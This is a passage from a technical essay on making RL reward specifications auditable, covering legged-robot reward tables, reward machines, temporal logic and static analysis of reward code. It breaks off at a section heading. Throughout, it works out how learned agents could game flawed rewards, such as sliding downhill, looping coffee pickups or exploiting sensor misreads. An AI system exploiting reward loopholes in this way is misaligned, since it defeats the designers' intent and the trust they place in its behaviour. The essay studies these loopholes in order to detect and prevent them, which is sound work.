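legged_gym has another way to stop robots from falling on purpose. An option called `only_positive_rewards` replaces any negative total with zero:

```python
total = max(total, 0)
```

With this line, continuing never lowers the robot's total reward, so falling can't increase it. LeggedGym-Ex has the same option and turns it on by default, with no fall penalty.

The drawback of clipping negative totals to 0 is that penalties stop mattering once they outweigh the rewards. Suppose a robot follows its commands fairly well, earning 1.2 points per second for tracking and turning, but bounces at 1 m/s, for a total of 1.2 − 2 = −0.8. A second robot tracks equally well but bounces at 3 m/s and drags two shanks along the ground, for a total of 1.2 − 18 − 2 = −18.8. After clipping, both receive 0, so the learning algorithm gets no signal from these steps that the second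 robot is doing much worse.

Clipping can also change which gait is best, even when the weights stay the same. Suppose a steady gait earns 0.5 points every second, while a lurching one earns 1.5 points in one second and −18.8 in the next. Without clipping, the steady gait earns 1 point over two seconds and the lurching gait earns −17.3. Clipping raises the −18.8 to 0, so the lurching gait earns 1.5 points, more than the steady gait.

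The position of the clipping line also matters. If the software added the H1's fall penalty of −4 before clipping, a fall would only lower that step's total from at most a few hundredths of a point to 0, and the penalty would nearly vanish. LeggedGym-Ex leaves the fall penalty out of the sum it clips. An auditor who has only the table can't see either choice, but a tool could read both from the configuration and the summing loop, which are short and the same for every robot.

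### Arbitrary code behind each name

The bounds above depended on knowing each function's range. In Isaac Lab's *Source code for isaaclab.managers.manager_term_cfg*, a reward term is any callable Python object that takes the whole environment as its first argument. It can read every sensor and setting, and the definition doesn't prevent it from changing them. Finding the range of such a function is undecidable in general, even if the table of weights has only five rows.

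Most term functions are only a few lines long, but a small detail in those lines can affect the reward more than the weight does. The LeggedGym-Ex guide includes an energy-efficiency term, with a weight of 0.1, that divides forward speed by the motors' power, adding 0.01 to the power to avoid division by zero. A robot walking at 1 m/s on 100 watts gets about 0.01 from this function. A robot that slides downhill at the same speed with its joints locked uses no mechanical power, so it gets 1/0.01 = 100. After weighting, the sliding robot gets 10 points per second, several times the combined maximum of the five terms in the table.

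Names and comments can mislead too. To avoid reward hacking, the same guide recommends replacing a plain reward for forward speed with a version that, according to its comment, also requires "active stepping". The added condition checks only whether the robot has received a command to move, so a robot that slides forward without stepping passes it.

Even the sign of a weight doesn't reliably show whether a term rewards or penalizes a behavior. One common term rewards long steps. When a foot lands, the term returns the time that foot spent in the air minus a threshold. With the guide's threshold of 0.3 seconds, a step of 0.2 seconds returns −0.1, so the term penalizes quick steps even though its weight is positive. The H1 configuration uses the same name, `feet_air_time`, for a different function, which rewards the robot for keeping exactly one foot on the ground and never returns more than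 its threshold of 0.4. With a weight of 0.25, this function can contribute at most 0.1 points per second, which a tool could establish from the line that caps the returned value.

Terms can also store state between calls. The air-time function in the LeggedGym-Ex guide keeps a timer for each foot and advances it by one step every time the software calls the function. The guide also suggests a debugging routine that prints all the terms every 100 steps by calling every reward function again. Each printout therefore adds 0.02 seconds to the timers of the feet in the air, which makes the robot's next reward for landing slightly too high. The error is tiny, but it shows that this reward depends on how often the function is called as well as on what the robot did.

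The surrounding software affects the reward in less obvious ways. mjlab computes rewards from positions and other derived quantities that are one physics substep old, to avoid an extra calculation. Its developers consider the delay negligible and note that it is constant, which seems a reasonable defense. In Isaac Lab, other code can replace a term's function or weight during training, so the table may have changed by the end of a run.

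The frameworks check little of this. LeggedGym-Ex stops with an error if a weight has no matching function, which catches misspelled names. It silently ignores a function that has no weight, and its documentation suggests that users add their own checks for wrong output shapes and invalid numbers. All three frameworks can also print each term's total separately, which is probably more useful in practice. The fall penalty of −4 showed up this way in Arm's log, but only after training had started.

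A fully readable reward would still leave much of the robot's behavior unexplained. Menlo found that reward changes alone did not make its walking policy work on the real robot. The policy worked only after the engineers made their models of the motors, timing and sensor data match the hardware more closely.

### Limits instead of weights

Several research groups have tried to reduce the number of weights, mainly because tuning them is slow. Kim, Oh and colleagues (2023), in *Not Only Rewards But Also Constraints*, say tuning often takes several months. They kept three reward terms, for following commands, low torque and smooth actions, and turned the rest into more than ten constraints. The agent maximizes the reward subject to these constraints.

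They use two kinds of constraint. One limits the probability of an unwanted event, such as a joint moving faster than its motor allows or the robot's trunk touching the ground. The other limits the average of a physical quantity, such as the speed of a foot while it is on the ground. An engineer who wants the robot to lift its feet at least 0.1 m sets that limit to 0.1 m. The software can take the limits on joint angles, speeds and torques from the robot's description file.

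The learning algorithm still has to combine everything into one number. For each constraint it adds

log(d − J) / t

to the objective, where J is the policy's expected discounted cost, d the limit and t a fixed setting. The logarithm falls steeply as J approaches d. Its slope is 1/(t · (d − J)), which acts like a weight that grows as the policy gets closer to the limit. With t = 100, a policy with a margin of 1 feels a weight of 0.01, and one with a margin of 0.01 feels a weight of 1. The algorithm therefore sets the weights that an engineer would otherwise tune.

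Kim and colleagues trained controllers for six four-legged robots and one two-legged robot in this way, in simulation and on real hardware. For a new robot, they scaled the torque coefficient by the robot's mass and then adjusted only that coefficient. This is good evidence that constraints save work on walking robots.

An auditor can test each limit against recorded walks. A recording can show whether the trunk touches the ground in at most 1% of steps, but it can't show that a collision weight of −1.0 is wrong. The limits apply to averages over the training conditions, so they don't rule out a violation on any particular step. The algorithm also loosens a limit during training if the current policy can't meet it, so someone has to check that the final policy meets the original limit. The functions that measure the limited quantities are still ordinary code. All three remaining reward terms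 are penalties, so if a fall ends the episode, an auditor has to check here too whether falling increases the total reward.

*Constraints as Rewards* (Ishihara, Takasugi and colleagues, 2025) goes further and removes the reward terms altogether. It trains a robot with wheels on telescopic legs to stand up, with the whole task written as inequalities. Each inequality has a multiplier, a weight that the algorithm raises while the robot violates the inequality and lowers otherwise. The list of conditions for success is clearer to a reader than a list of weights, but the balance between the conditions at any moment exists only in the training run. Kim and colleagues avoided multipliers because such methods are sensitive to the multipliers' starting values and often make training unstable.

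Potential-based shaping keeps the weights but makes them matter less. The designer picks a function Φ that scores states, for example by how upright the robot is, and adds γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) to the reward whenever the robot moves from state s to state s′. Over an episode the discounted sum is

(γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)) + γ(γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)) + … = −Φ(s₀),

provided that Φ counts as zero at the end. Everything cancels except the score of the starting state, which the robot can't influence, so the term can't change which policy is best, whatever its weight. Learning could still suffer from a bad weight. Jeon, Heim and colleagues (2023) tested this on a simulated humanoid in *Benchmarking Potential Based Rewards for Learning Humanoid Locomotion*. Training tolerated weights from 0.1 to 10 times the nominal value, much better than with ordinary shaping terms, although it was only marginally faster.

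This makes potential-based terms the easiest to audit. A tool that recognizes the form γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) only has to check that Φ depends on the state alone. It can then ignore the term when determining which behavior the reward favors. But this works only if the negative steps cancel the positive ones. With `only_positive_rewards` switched on, a robot that repeatedly leans over and straightens up could collect the reward for straightening without receiving the full penalty for leaning.

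## Reward machines: a language restricted so that rewards can be checked

In the walking-robot software, a tool can read the table of weights but can establish little about the Python functions that the table names. A reward machine restricts how the reward is computed as well as how it is laid out. It is a finite-state machine that takes only events as input, such as "the robot picked up the coffee", and in the simplest version it outputs only fixed numbers. In *Reward Machines*, Toro Icarte, Klassen and colleagues (2020) mainly wanted to make learning faster. They point out that an agent usually has to discover its reward by trial and error, even though a programmer wrote the reward function and could show it to the agent. A reward machine's visible structure also lets an auditor answer several questions with standard algorithms.

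### States, events and rewards

A simple reward machine consists of a finite set of states U, a starting state u₀, a set F of final states that end the episode, a transition function δ_u and a reward function δ_r. The designer also chooses a finite set of propositions, statements such as "the robot is at the coffee machine" that are true or false at each step. At each step, the machine receives the set σ of true propositions, outputs the reward δ_r(u, σ) and moves from its state u to δ_u(u, σ). A separate labelling function computes σ from the environment's state before the action, the action, and the state after it.

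Toro Icarte and colleagues use the example of a robot that fetches coffee for an office. In the variant below, the robot can also put the coffee down and gets a bonus for picking it up. Any event not listed gives a reward of 0 and leaves the machine's state unchanged.

| State | Event | Next state | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| no coffee | pick up | coffee | 0.3 |
| coffee | drop | no coffee | 0 |
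| coffee | deliver | done | 1 |

The robot gets a reward of 1 for entering the office with coffee and 0 for entering without it, so the reward depends on whether the robot got coffee earlier. Researchers call a reward Markov if it depends only on the current step. If the environment's state is just the robot's position, this reward is not Markov, but it becomes Markov once the agent also observes the reward machine's state.

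The speed-up comes from using each experience several times. If the robot enters the office before it has found any coffee, the software can look up the reward that step would have received in the state "coffee". The robot then learns the way to the office even though the trip brought no reward.

### From temporal logic to a machine

Designers can also write the task as a formula and let software build the machine. Camacho, Toro Icarte and colleagues, in *LTL and Beyond*, describe translations from several languages. One is linear temporal logic (LTL), which extends "and", "or" and "not" with the operators next, until, eventually and always. In their example from a game like Minecraft, the task "collect wood and iron in any order, then use the factory" becomes

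eventually(wood and eventually factory) and eventually(iron and eventually factory).

The software turns the formula into a deterministic finite automaton, a finite-state machine that accepts or rejects sequences of events, and attaches a reward to reaching an accepting state. Regular expressions work the same way, because these automata recognize exactly the regular languages. The number of states can grow doubly exponentially, roughly as 2^(2^n) for a formula of length n, but Camacho and colleagues say that the existing tools work well in practice.

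LTL describes infinite sequences, but a reward machine must give rewards after finitely many steps. "Always avoid zombies" can be translated into a reward machine because a single encounter settles that the agent has failed, but "always eventually recharge" cannot, because no finite record can establish whether a robot will go on recharging forever. Every formula in LTLf, the version of LTL for finite sequences, can be translated. *Learning Optimal and Sample-Efficient Decision Policies with Guarantees* (2026) therefore ranks reward machines as equal in expressive power to regular expressions and below full LTL.

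### Checks that become algorithms

If every reward is a fixed number, the machine is a finite graph, and textbook methods answer questions that are undecidable for Python.

| Question | Method | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Can the machine ever pay a reward? | search the graph from the starting state | proportional to the number of transitions |
| Do two deterministic machines pay the same at every step of every event sequence? | run both together and compare rewards in each pair of states they can reach | at most the product of the two numbers of states, times the number of possible inputs |
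| Is there a loop with a positive total? | the Bellman–Ford shortest-path algorithm, with signs reversed | at most states times transitions |
| What is the highest possible return? | solve the machine as a small decision problem | polynomial |
| Can any event sequence satisfy this LTL formula? | satisfiability checker | PSPACE-complete |

"PSPACE-complete" means in practice that the memory needed grows only polynomially with the length of the formula, but all known algorithms can take exponential time. Bauer and Haslum proved in *LTL Goal Specifications Revisited* that the problem is just as hard for a version of the logic that works with finite sequences.

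The number of transitions can be large, because twenty propositions allow 2^20, or about a million, inputs in every state. Designers avoid listing them by putting a formula on each transition, such as "office and not decoration". A tool then has to check whether each formula can be true, which is NP-complete in general but takes no noticeable time for formulas this short.

The checks cover all sequences of events, including those that the environment never produces. If the search finds no route to a reward, no agent can earn that reward in any environment, but the robot may be unable to take a route that the search does find. Equivalence checks have the same limit. *Joint Inference of Reward Machines and Policies for Reinforcement Learning* (2019) points out that different machines can encode the same reward function for a given environment, because they differ only on sequences that cannot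 occur there. A check may therefore report a difference that never affects rewards in that environment, but if it finds no difference, the two machines give the same rewards in every environment.

### The coffee loop

A search for positive loops finds one in the coffee machine. Picking up pays 0.3 and dropping pays 0, so each round adds 0.3. With a discount factor of 0.99 and one event per step, repeating the two forever returns

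0.3 + 0.99² · 0.3 + 0.99⁴ · 0.3 + … = 0.3 / (1 − 0.99²) ≈ 15.1.

Picking up the coffee and delivering it gives a return of 0.3 + 0.99 · 1 = 1.29. The loop's total exceeds this at the fifth pick-up, on the ninth step, when it reaches 1.44.

Toro Icarte and colleagues describe a calculation that would reveal the fault. To generate hints for the agent, they treat the machine as a decision problem in which the agent can make any event happen, and work out the best return from each state. For this machine, the best return from the starting state would be 15.1, far more than the reward intended for a cup of coffee.

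How much a real robot gains from the loop depends on the building's layout. If it has to walk between dropping the coffee and picking it up again, each round takes longer, but looping still earns more reward than delivering immediately as long as a round takes at most 26 steps. Some loops are intentional, such as an endless patrol, so a person has to judge whether the loop behind a warning is a mistake.

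Agents do find such loops. Klassen's slides *Policy invariance under reward transformations* (2016) describe an agent that was learning to ride a simulated bicycle to a goal. It earned reward for moving toward the goal and lost nothing for moving away, so it rode in circles.

### Making the loop worth nothing

The obvious fix is a penalty of 0.3 for dropping the coffee. The rewards in the loop then add up to 0, so a search that ignores discounting no longer finds the loop. But the penalty comes one step after the bonus and is discounted slightly more, so repeating the loop forever still has a value of (0.3 − 0.99 · 0.3) / (1 − 0.99²) ≈ 0.15.

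Potential-based shaping, the term γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) from the walking robots example, gives the exact penalty. In *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, Ng, Harada and Russell (1999) proved that such terms leave the optimal policies unchanged. They also proved that any shaping reward without this form makes the wrong policy optimal for some environments and task rewards.

In the coffee machine, let the potential Φ be 0.3/0.99 ≈ 0.303 with coffee and 0 otherwise. Picking up coffee then gives a reward of 0.99 · 0.303 = 0.3, as before, and dropping it gives −0.303. A round of picking up and dropping that starts without coffee returns 0.3 − 0.99 · (0.3/0.99) = 0, so any number of rounds also returns 0. The reward for delivering is now 1 − 0.303 = 0.697. Picking up and delivering therefore returns 0.3 + 0.99 · 0.697 = 0.99, the same as with no bonus.

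Another term, easy to forget, is the bonus for waiting with the coffee in hand, which must be 0.99 · 0.303 − 0.303, or about −0.003 per step. Without this term, the robot could gain about 0.03 a round by picking up the coffee, holding it for ten steps while discounting shrinks the coming penalty, and then dropping it. A tool can catch the omission if the file lists the bonuses separately from the task reward. Each transition gives one linear equation with the potentials as unknowns, and the bonuses are safe if the equations have a solution.

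### Where comparing machines stops being decidable

Two machines can give rewards at different times and still assign the same return to every sequence of events. With a discount factor of 0.99, for example, one might give 0.99 now and the other 1 on the next step. To compare returns, a tool can run two deterministic machines on the same events, subtract their rewards at each step and calculate the largest total discounted difference that any sequence can produce. Theorists study such machines as discounted-sum automata, a type of weighted automaton (a finite-state machine with numbers on its transitions). *Exact and Approximate Determinization of Discounted-Sum Automata* (2014) cites polynomial-time algorithms for the deterministic case.

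In a nondeterministic machine, one event can lead to several next states, and a sequence of events receives the value of its best path. A designer might want this to resolve ambiguity in the robot's favor, for example by counting a delivery toward whichever of two orders makes the total higher. Such machines can express rewards that no deterministic machine can, according to *Determinization of Integral Discounted-Sum Automata is Decidable* (2023).

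They are harder to compare because a path that is behind may still catch up, so a tool has to track how far each path lags behind the best one. Suppose that all rewards are whole numbers and that the tool measures each lag by the reward needed at the current step to close it. Every step then divides the lag by γ. With γ = 0.5, the lag doubles and remains a whole number. Only finitely many whole-number lags are small enough to make up, so the tool can list them all. With γ = 0.99, every step multiplies the lag by 100/99, and infinitely many different fractions can arise.

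If 1/γ is a whole number, deciding whether one nondeterministic machine always gives at least as much discounted reward as another is PSPACE-complete, according to *Automata-based Quantitative Verification* (2020). For other discount factors, including γ = 0.99, *On the Comparison of Discounted-Sum Automata with Multiple Discount Factors* (Boker and Hefetz, 2023) lists the problem as open. Discount factors in reinforcement learning usually fall in this open case, because they are close to 1.

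Boker and Hefetz found an algorithm for comparing a nondeterministic machine with a deterministic one, for any rational discount factor. It decides whether the two always give the same return and whether the nondeterministic one ever gives more. They also proved that the comparison becomes undecidable if different transitions can have different discount factors, because such machines can encode the halting problem. *The Target Discounted-Sum Problem* (2025) shows that the comparison needs only polynomial memory for a milder form of nondeterminism, in which all paths for the same sequence have the same value.

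Leaving out the discount factor doesn't help, because Daniel Krob proved that no algorithm can decide whether two nondeterministic machines that add up their numbers give the same result on every input. *Determinization of Min-Plus Weighted Automata is Decidable* (Almagor, Arbel and Sheinvald, 2025) proves that an algorithm can decide whether such a machine has a deterministic equivalent. Reward machines avoid these problems because the standard definition allows only one next state for each current state and input.

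### Machines with more memory

A finite-state machine can't count without limit or remember arbitrarily long paths. Researchers have extended reward machines in several ways, and each extension affects the checks differently.

*FORM* (Ardon, Parac and colleagues, 2025) considers the task "visit all the yellow checkpoints, then any blue one, then the goal". An ordinary machine needs separate states to track which yellow checkpoints the agent has visited, and can need 2^n states for n checkpoints. *FORM*'s machines use first-order logic, which can express "all" and "any", so one transition covers the whole group. Because there are finitely many objects and the machine only needs to track which have been visited, a tool can expand it into an ordinary machine and run every check. However, the expanded machine again needs up to 1,024 states for ten yellow checkpoints, and a result for ten doesn't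 carry over to eleven.

*Pushdown Reward Machines for Reinforcement Learning* (Varricchione, Klassen and colleagues, 2025) adds a stack, an unlimited memory in which the machine can read only the latest entry. The machine can then reward an agent for finding a treasure in a maze and returning by the same path, by storing each move and deleting it when the agent reverses it. Standard algorithms can still decide in polynomial time whether a machine with a stack can ever give a reward. Géraud Sénizergues proved in 1997 that equivalence of deterministic machines is also decidable, but the known bounds on the running time are far beyond anything practical. With a stack, auditors lose the ability to check whether a new version rewards only behavior that the old version also rewarded, because no algorithm can decide this in general.

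The unlimited memory also caused difficulties for Varricchione and colleagues, who wanted to check whether an agent that sees only the top k entries of the stack can do as well as one that sees the whole stack. Their test compares all possible stack contents, so they have to limit the stack's size, for example to the number of steps in an episode. With four directions and 20 steps, the stack can have up to 1.5 trillion different contents. An agent that sees only the top entry has to distinguish just five cases, and in the maze it does as well as one that sees the whole stack.

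*Counting Reward Automata* (Bester, Rosman and colleagues, 2023) adds counters to reward machines. With one counter, a machine can reward an agent for visiting the letter A any number of times, then B, then C as many times as A. Two counters can simulate any Turing machine, so Rice's theorem applies again, and even whether a machine can ever give a reward is undecidable. Bester and colleagues present this power as an advantage, which it is for a designer. They focus on episodes of limited length, in which the counters can take only finitely many values. With two counters that rise by at most 1 per step and an episode of 1,000 steps, each state of the machine becomes about a million states. A computer can search that many, but every further counter multiplies the number by a thousand.

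### Code behind the events

In the general version of the original definition, each state of the machine outputs a reward function instead of a number. Toro Icarte and colleagues note that a machine with a single state can express any Markov reward. An engineer could therefore put any Python reward function into a one-state machine, including one that runs an arbitrary program first, and none of the checks above would apply to it.

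Both versions are in current use. *RM-VLM* (2026) defines rewards as fixed numbers, while *On Tackling Complex Tasks with Reward Machines and Signal Temporal Logics* (2026) defines them as functions. *Safe Reinforcement Learning of Autonomous Highway Driving* (2026) defines them as numbers and mentions the general form in brackets. So an auditor can't tell from the name "reward machine" which version a team has used.

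The labelling function is a second escape hatch, and even simple reward machines need one. A tool can prove that the reward machine for the coffee task gives a reward of 1 only after the event "deliver", but not that the labelling code reports this event only when somebody has received a coffee. Suppose that a camera mistakes a certain corner for the office in 20% of steps. With a discount factor of 0.99, a robot that waits there with the coffee has an expected return V = 0.2 + 0.8 · 0.99 · V, which gives V ≈ 0.96. A real delivery on the tenth step has a discounted return of only 0.99⁹ ≈ 0.91, so the robot does better by waiting for the camera to make a mistake, even though the reward machine contains no error.

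Most methods that learn reward machines from data assume perfect labels, which Parac, Nodari and colleagues (2026) call a key limitation in *Robust Reward Machine Learning and Execution in Noisy Environments*. Their method, Prob-IRM, uses each sensor report to calculate how likely it is that the event happened. It then learns a machine that fits the more certain event histories, and learns a new one whenever the agent produces a history that the current machine probably would not accept. Agents trained this way did about as well as agents with handcrafted machines, and better than agents that used a recurrent neural network as memory. This improves training, but an auditor who has checked the learned machine still needs to know how often the sensors are wrong, and where.

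*Reinforcement Learning with Symbolic Reward Machines* (2026) replaces the labelling function with logical conditions that the machine evaluates directly on the environment's state, such as "the distance to the office is below 1 m". If the conditions use only linear arithmetic, an SMT solver can decide whether each one can be true and whether any two can be true at once. The approach suits environments whose state already consists of positions and speeds. If the state is a camera image, somebody would have to define "office" as a formula over pixels.

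### Tasks that don't fit a reward

Abel, Dabney and colleagues (2021) proved in *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward* that some tasks cannot be expressed by any Markov reward. A task in their paper can be, for example, a set of acceptable policies. Suppose a robot may circle a building clockwise or counterclockwise but must not mix the two. If a Markov reward makes both policies optimal, then both directions are optimal in every corridor, so a policy that goes clockwise in one corridor and counterclockwise in the next is also optimal, even though the robot just shuttles between them. For small environments with known rules, Abel and colleagues give a polynomial-time algorithm that either constructs a suitable reward or reports that none exists.

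A reward machine solves the problem of the two directions by recording the robot's first turn, but it can't solve every such problem. For example, if a security robot should choose its route at random, no reward machine can make random choice the only optimal policy. The environment and the machine together form an ordinary decision process, and a finite, discounted process always has a deterministic optimal policy.

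### How well people read the formulas

None of these checks can show that a formula describes the task its author had in mind, so people have to be able to read it. In *STL*, Siu, Leahy and Mann (2023) tested how well 62 adults, 13 of them familiar with formal methods, could do this. The formulas were in signal temporal logic, a relative of LTL that can refer to measured quantities and time intervals. They constrained a team's plans in a game of capture the flag on a grid. For each of 30 formulas, participants decided whether every plan that satisfied it would win, some plan that satisfied it could lose, or no plan could satisfy it.

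On average, participants were right 45% of the time, with a standard deviation of 20 percentage points. Random guessing among three answers would give 33%. They tended to approve formulas, and were usually right about valid ones but usually wrong about those that allowed a loss, the ones an auditor most needs to catch. They were almost as confident when wrong as when right. Showing the formula as English text or as a decision tree made no significant difference. Siu and colleagues also reviewed 25 papers that called such formulas interpretable, and none had tested the claim on people.

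Writing formulas is difficult too. In *Little Tricky Logic* (2022), Greenman, Saarinen and colleagues developed questions about LTL with 90 students, then gave them to 57 other students, 29 researchers and a final group of 11 students. These three groups got 47%, 28% and 47% of the answers wrong when translating English into LTL, and 23%, 15% and 24% wrong when translating LTL into English. The most common mistake when writing formulas was to leave out an "always". A rule such as "if the alarm sounds, stop" then applies only to the first step, and a reward machine built from it would ignore every later alarm.

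A satisfiability check catches few of these mistakes. Some students described a light that stays on until it goes off as "(always red) until (not red)". This formula can never be true if the light starts on, which is the case the students meant. But it is true if the light starts off, so a checker would accept it, although Greenman and colleagues call it unsatisfiable.

Experts also make mistakes with LTLf, the version that translates fully into reward machines. In *Misconceptions in Finite-Trace and Infinite-Trace Linear Temporal Logic*, Greenman, Prasad and colleagues surveyed 24 people at or connected with a research symposium on such logics. The participants made mistakes in 34% of the formulas they wrote and 20% of their descriptions of given formulas. But when asked whether a particular sequence of events satisfies a formula, they got only 8% of the answers wrong.

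This suggests another use for the equivalence algorithm. When two machines differ, it can produce a short sequence of events for which they give different rewards. An author who is unsure which of two formulas to use could look at that sequence and decide whether it deserves the reward, which is presumably easier than interpreting either formula. *Eventually, Understanding* (Prasad, Greenman and colleagues, 2026) contrasts two readings of "x until y" in a similar way. The correct reading allows x to continue once y becomes true, while the other requires it to stop.

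## One reward program put through static analysis and type checking

Reward machines work with events, whereas rewards for walking robots depend on measured quantities such as speed and power, so most engineers go on writing them in Python. Static analysis can still establish facts about such code if the team accepts false alarms or supplies extra information. The energy-efficiency reward in the LeggedGym-Ex guide is short enough to put through several tools by hand. Without the code that handles many simulated robots at once, it amounts to this:

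```python
power = sum(abs(torque[j] * joint_speed[j]) for j in joints)
efficiency = forward_vel / (power + 0.01)
reward = max(efficiency, 0)
```

For ordinary walking at 1 m/s on 100 watts, it returns the 0.01 calculated earlier, and the framework multiplies that by the weight of 0.1.

### Interval analysis by hand

*Abstract interpretation* (Cousot and Cousot, 1977) describes computing with rough descriptions of values as the common basis of program analysis methods that had seemed unrelated. A simple description of a number is an interval that contains it, and each operation in the program becomes an operation on intervals. The sum of two intervals runs from the sum of their lower ends to the sum of their upper ends. Dividing [a, b] by [c, d] gives [a/d, b/c] if a ≥ 0 and c > 0.

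Suppose an engineer declares that forward velocity stays between 0 and 3 m/s and power between 0 and 500 watts.

| Expression | Interval |
|---|---|
| `forward_vel` | [0, 3] |
| `power` | [0, 500] |
| `power + 0.01` | [0.01, 500.01] |
| `efficiency` | [0/500.01, 3/0.01] = [0, 300] |
| `reward` | [0, 300] |

This proves that the function never divides by zero and always returns a number from 0 to 300, for every speed and power in the declared ranges. The analysis is sound because each step keeps every value the real calculation could produce, and perhaps some it couldn't.

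Small edits to the code change the result. Without `abs`, a braking motor would count as negative power, the denominator could be anything from −499.99 to 500.01, and the tool would correctly warn of a division by zero. The troubleshooting advice in the same guide is to add 10⁻⁸ to denominators. Doing that here instead of adding 0.01 would raise the upper limit from 300 to 300 million.

After weighting, a value of 300 adds 30 points per second, which is 20 times the combined maximum of the five terms in the example configuration. The peak is also 30,000 times what the function returns for ordinary walking. A tool could flag the term for either reason before training begins.

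### Whether the alarm is false

A robot would get the maximum reward by moving at 3 m/s while its joints use no power. Interval analysis treats speed and power as independent and doesn't model the physics that might rule out this combination, so the warning could be a false alarm.

In this case the fault is real. When the robot uses no power, the weighted term gives it 10 points per meter, compared with 0.001 points per meter for walking at 1 m/s on 100 watts. A robot sliding downhill with locked joints earns the higher rate, as the section on walking robots described. On flat ground, a robot could earn it by leaping and holding its joints still in the air. At 1 m/s, doing this for 0.2 seconds earns 2 points, more than perfect tracking earns in a whole second.

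The figure of 300 is probably too high because simulated joints rarely stay perfectly still. If each of 12 joints trembles at 0.01 rad/s against a torque of 5 newton-meters, the power is 0.6 watts, and a robot moving at 3 m/s gets a reward of 4.9. That is still nearly 500 times the reward for ordinary walking. For a robot that can't coast, such as one dragging a heavy sled uphill, the same warning about the same code would be mostly false.

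### Adding relations between variables

Some false alarms come from the arithmetic alone. Suppose a designer changes the formula to v/(v + P + 0.01), where v is the velocity and P the power. The result can never exceed 1, because the denominator is always larger than the numerator. Interval analysis still gives [0, 300], because it treats the two occurrences of v as independent and divides [0, 3] by [0.01, 503.01].

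A relational domain keeps such connections. The classic example, the polyhedral domain, stores linear inequalities between variables, such as "the numerator is at most the denominator". Urban and Miné (2021), in *A Review of Formal Methods applied to Machine Learning*, describe it as more precise than intervals but requiring much more computation.

It can also store an assumption about the robot. Suppose that moving one meter always takes at least 50 joules, so that P ≥ 50v. Then v ≤ P/50 < (P + 0.01)/50, and therefore

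v/(P + 0.01) < 1/50 = 0.02.

Assuming that P is at least 50v lowers the limit from 300 to 0.02, only twice the value for ordinary walking. A polyhedral tool needs a special rule to derive this limit because the last step is a division, which is not linear. A sliding or leaping robot violates the assumption, so the training software would have to check it at every step and report any violation.

Changing the code is safer. If the function divides by `max(power, 20) + 0.01`, interval analysis gives an upper limit of 3/20.01, or about 0.15, without any assumption about energy use. The robot then gets no extra reward for reducing its power below 20 watts, which seems a small loss.

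### Loops

The engineer chose the 500-watt limit, but a tool could also calculate a limit from the sum over the joints. If torques stay between −40 and 40 newton-meters and joint speeds between −20 and 20 rad/s, each joint adds between 0 and 800 watts. With 12 joints, the analysis goes through the loop 12 times and gets a total between 0 and 9,600 watts.

The same code works for robots with any number of joints. If the tool has no value for that number, the interval grows from [0, 0] to [0, 800], [0, 1,600] and so on without end. Abstract interpretation stops this with widening. When an upper end keeps rising, the tool replaces it with infinity and goes through the loop again. That pass leaves [0, ∞) unchanged, so the analysis can stop. The upper limit on the reward is still 300, because it depends only on the lowest possible power.

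Widening matters more for the air-time term in the same guide. This term uses timers that increase by 0.02 seconds at every step while a foot is off the ground. The analysis widens each timer to [0, ∞) and finds no upper limit on the reward for landing. A 20-second episode limits the reward in practice, but the warning is still useful because the term favors keeping a foot in the air. Over 19 seconds, a foot that alternates between half a second in the air and half a second on the ground lands 19 times and earns 19 × (0.5 − 0.3) = 3.8. A foot that stays up for all 19 seconds and lands once earns 18.7. Discounting by a factor of 0.99 per step makes the 19-second hold unattractive, but two-second holds with half a second on the ground between them still return more than twice as much as the half-second steps (0.87 against 0.39).

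These methods work on much larger programs than a reward function. Urban and Miné describe Astrée, an analyzer that aircraft makers use to prove that embedded C code has no run-time errors. It combines more than 40 abstract domains and handles programs of a few million lines with very few false alarms. That precision took years of work on one kind of program, and nobody has done the same for reward functions written in Python.

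### Units as types

A type checker looks for a different class of mistakes. It compares the labels on a program's variables and rejects the program if they don't fit together. If the labels were units, it would reject the energy-efficiency reward when the framework added it to the other terms.

*A Discipline of Programming with Quantities* (2022) writes a unit as a list of exponents for length, mass and time. Velocity is (1, 0, −1) and power is (2, 1, −3). Dividing velocity by power subtracts the exponents, which gives (−1, −1, 2), the unit 1/newton. The velocity-tracking term is an exponential and has no unit, which is written (0, 0, 0). Addition requires identical exponents, so adding this term to the quotient is an error.

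Labeling the weight as "0.1 newtons" would satisfy the checker but wouldn't explain the number. A more meaningful repair is to multiply v/P by the robot's weight in newtons, mg, which gives the dimensionless quantity mgv/P. For a 12 kg robot walking at 1 m/s on 100 watts, this is about 1.2. *Improving Controller Generalization with Dimensionless Markov Decision Processes* (2025) says that machine-learning practice often ignores dimensions, and it uses the Buckingham Π theorem to construct such quantities systematically. Force, velocity and power involve only two independent dimensions, so the theorem gives only one independent dimensionless combination. An engineer could reuse a weight on mgv/P for a heavier robot more safely than a weight on v/P.

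Checking units would also have caught the error that shrank the humanoid's fall penalty, in which the software multiplied −200 points by a time step of 0.02 seconds. Multiplying a tracking weight in points per second by seconds gives points. The fall penalty is already in points, so multiplying it by seconds gives point-seconds, and the checker would report an error where the code adds these to a total in points.

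Unit checking requires a unit label on every constant and every quantity from the simulator. The 0.01 has to be in watts, and the 0.25 in the tracking formula has to be in m²/s². *A Domain-Specific Language and Editor for Parallel Particle Methods* (2017) builds such labels into a language for simulations, so that inconsistencies are caught before the program runs. *A Discipline of Programming with Quantities* reports that many library-based systems let programmers change a variable's dimensions partway through a program. Its own rules check both branches of every conditional. But a unit checker would accept the repaired formula, with 0.01 watts still added to the power, even though the formula now peaks at about 35,000.

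### Ranges as types

A refinement type combines an ordinary type with a condition, such as "a real number between 0 and 1". The checker accepts a function with such a return type only if it can prove that every result meets the condition. *From Axioms to Algorithms* (Li, 2025) uses a similar type in Lean, a programming language and proof assistant. It defines a lottery as a function that assigns a number to each outcome, together with a proof that the numbers are non-negative and add up to 1. Mixing two lotteries requires a proof that the mixing weight lies between 0 and 1.

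A framework could require each term to have the type "between 0 and 1" before weighting. The tracking terms would pass because they always lie in that range. The energy-efficiency reward would fail, and the designer would have to add an upper limit. With `min(max(efficiency, 0), 0.02)`, the term would return at most twice its value for ordinary walking. The maximum total could then be calculated from the weights alone.

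The conditions on the inputs are harder to enforce. Nothing in the Python code proves that the simulator's velocity stays below 3 m/s. Without a run-time check on the values the simulator passes to the reward function, the result holds only if the velocity stays below that limit.

### A solver and a proof

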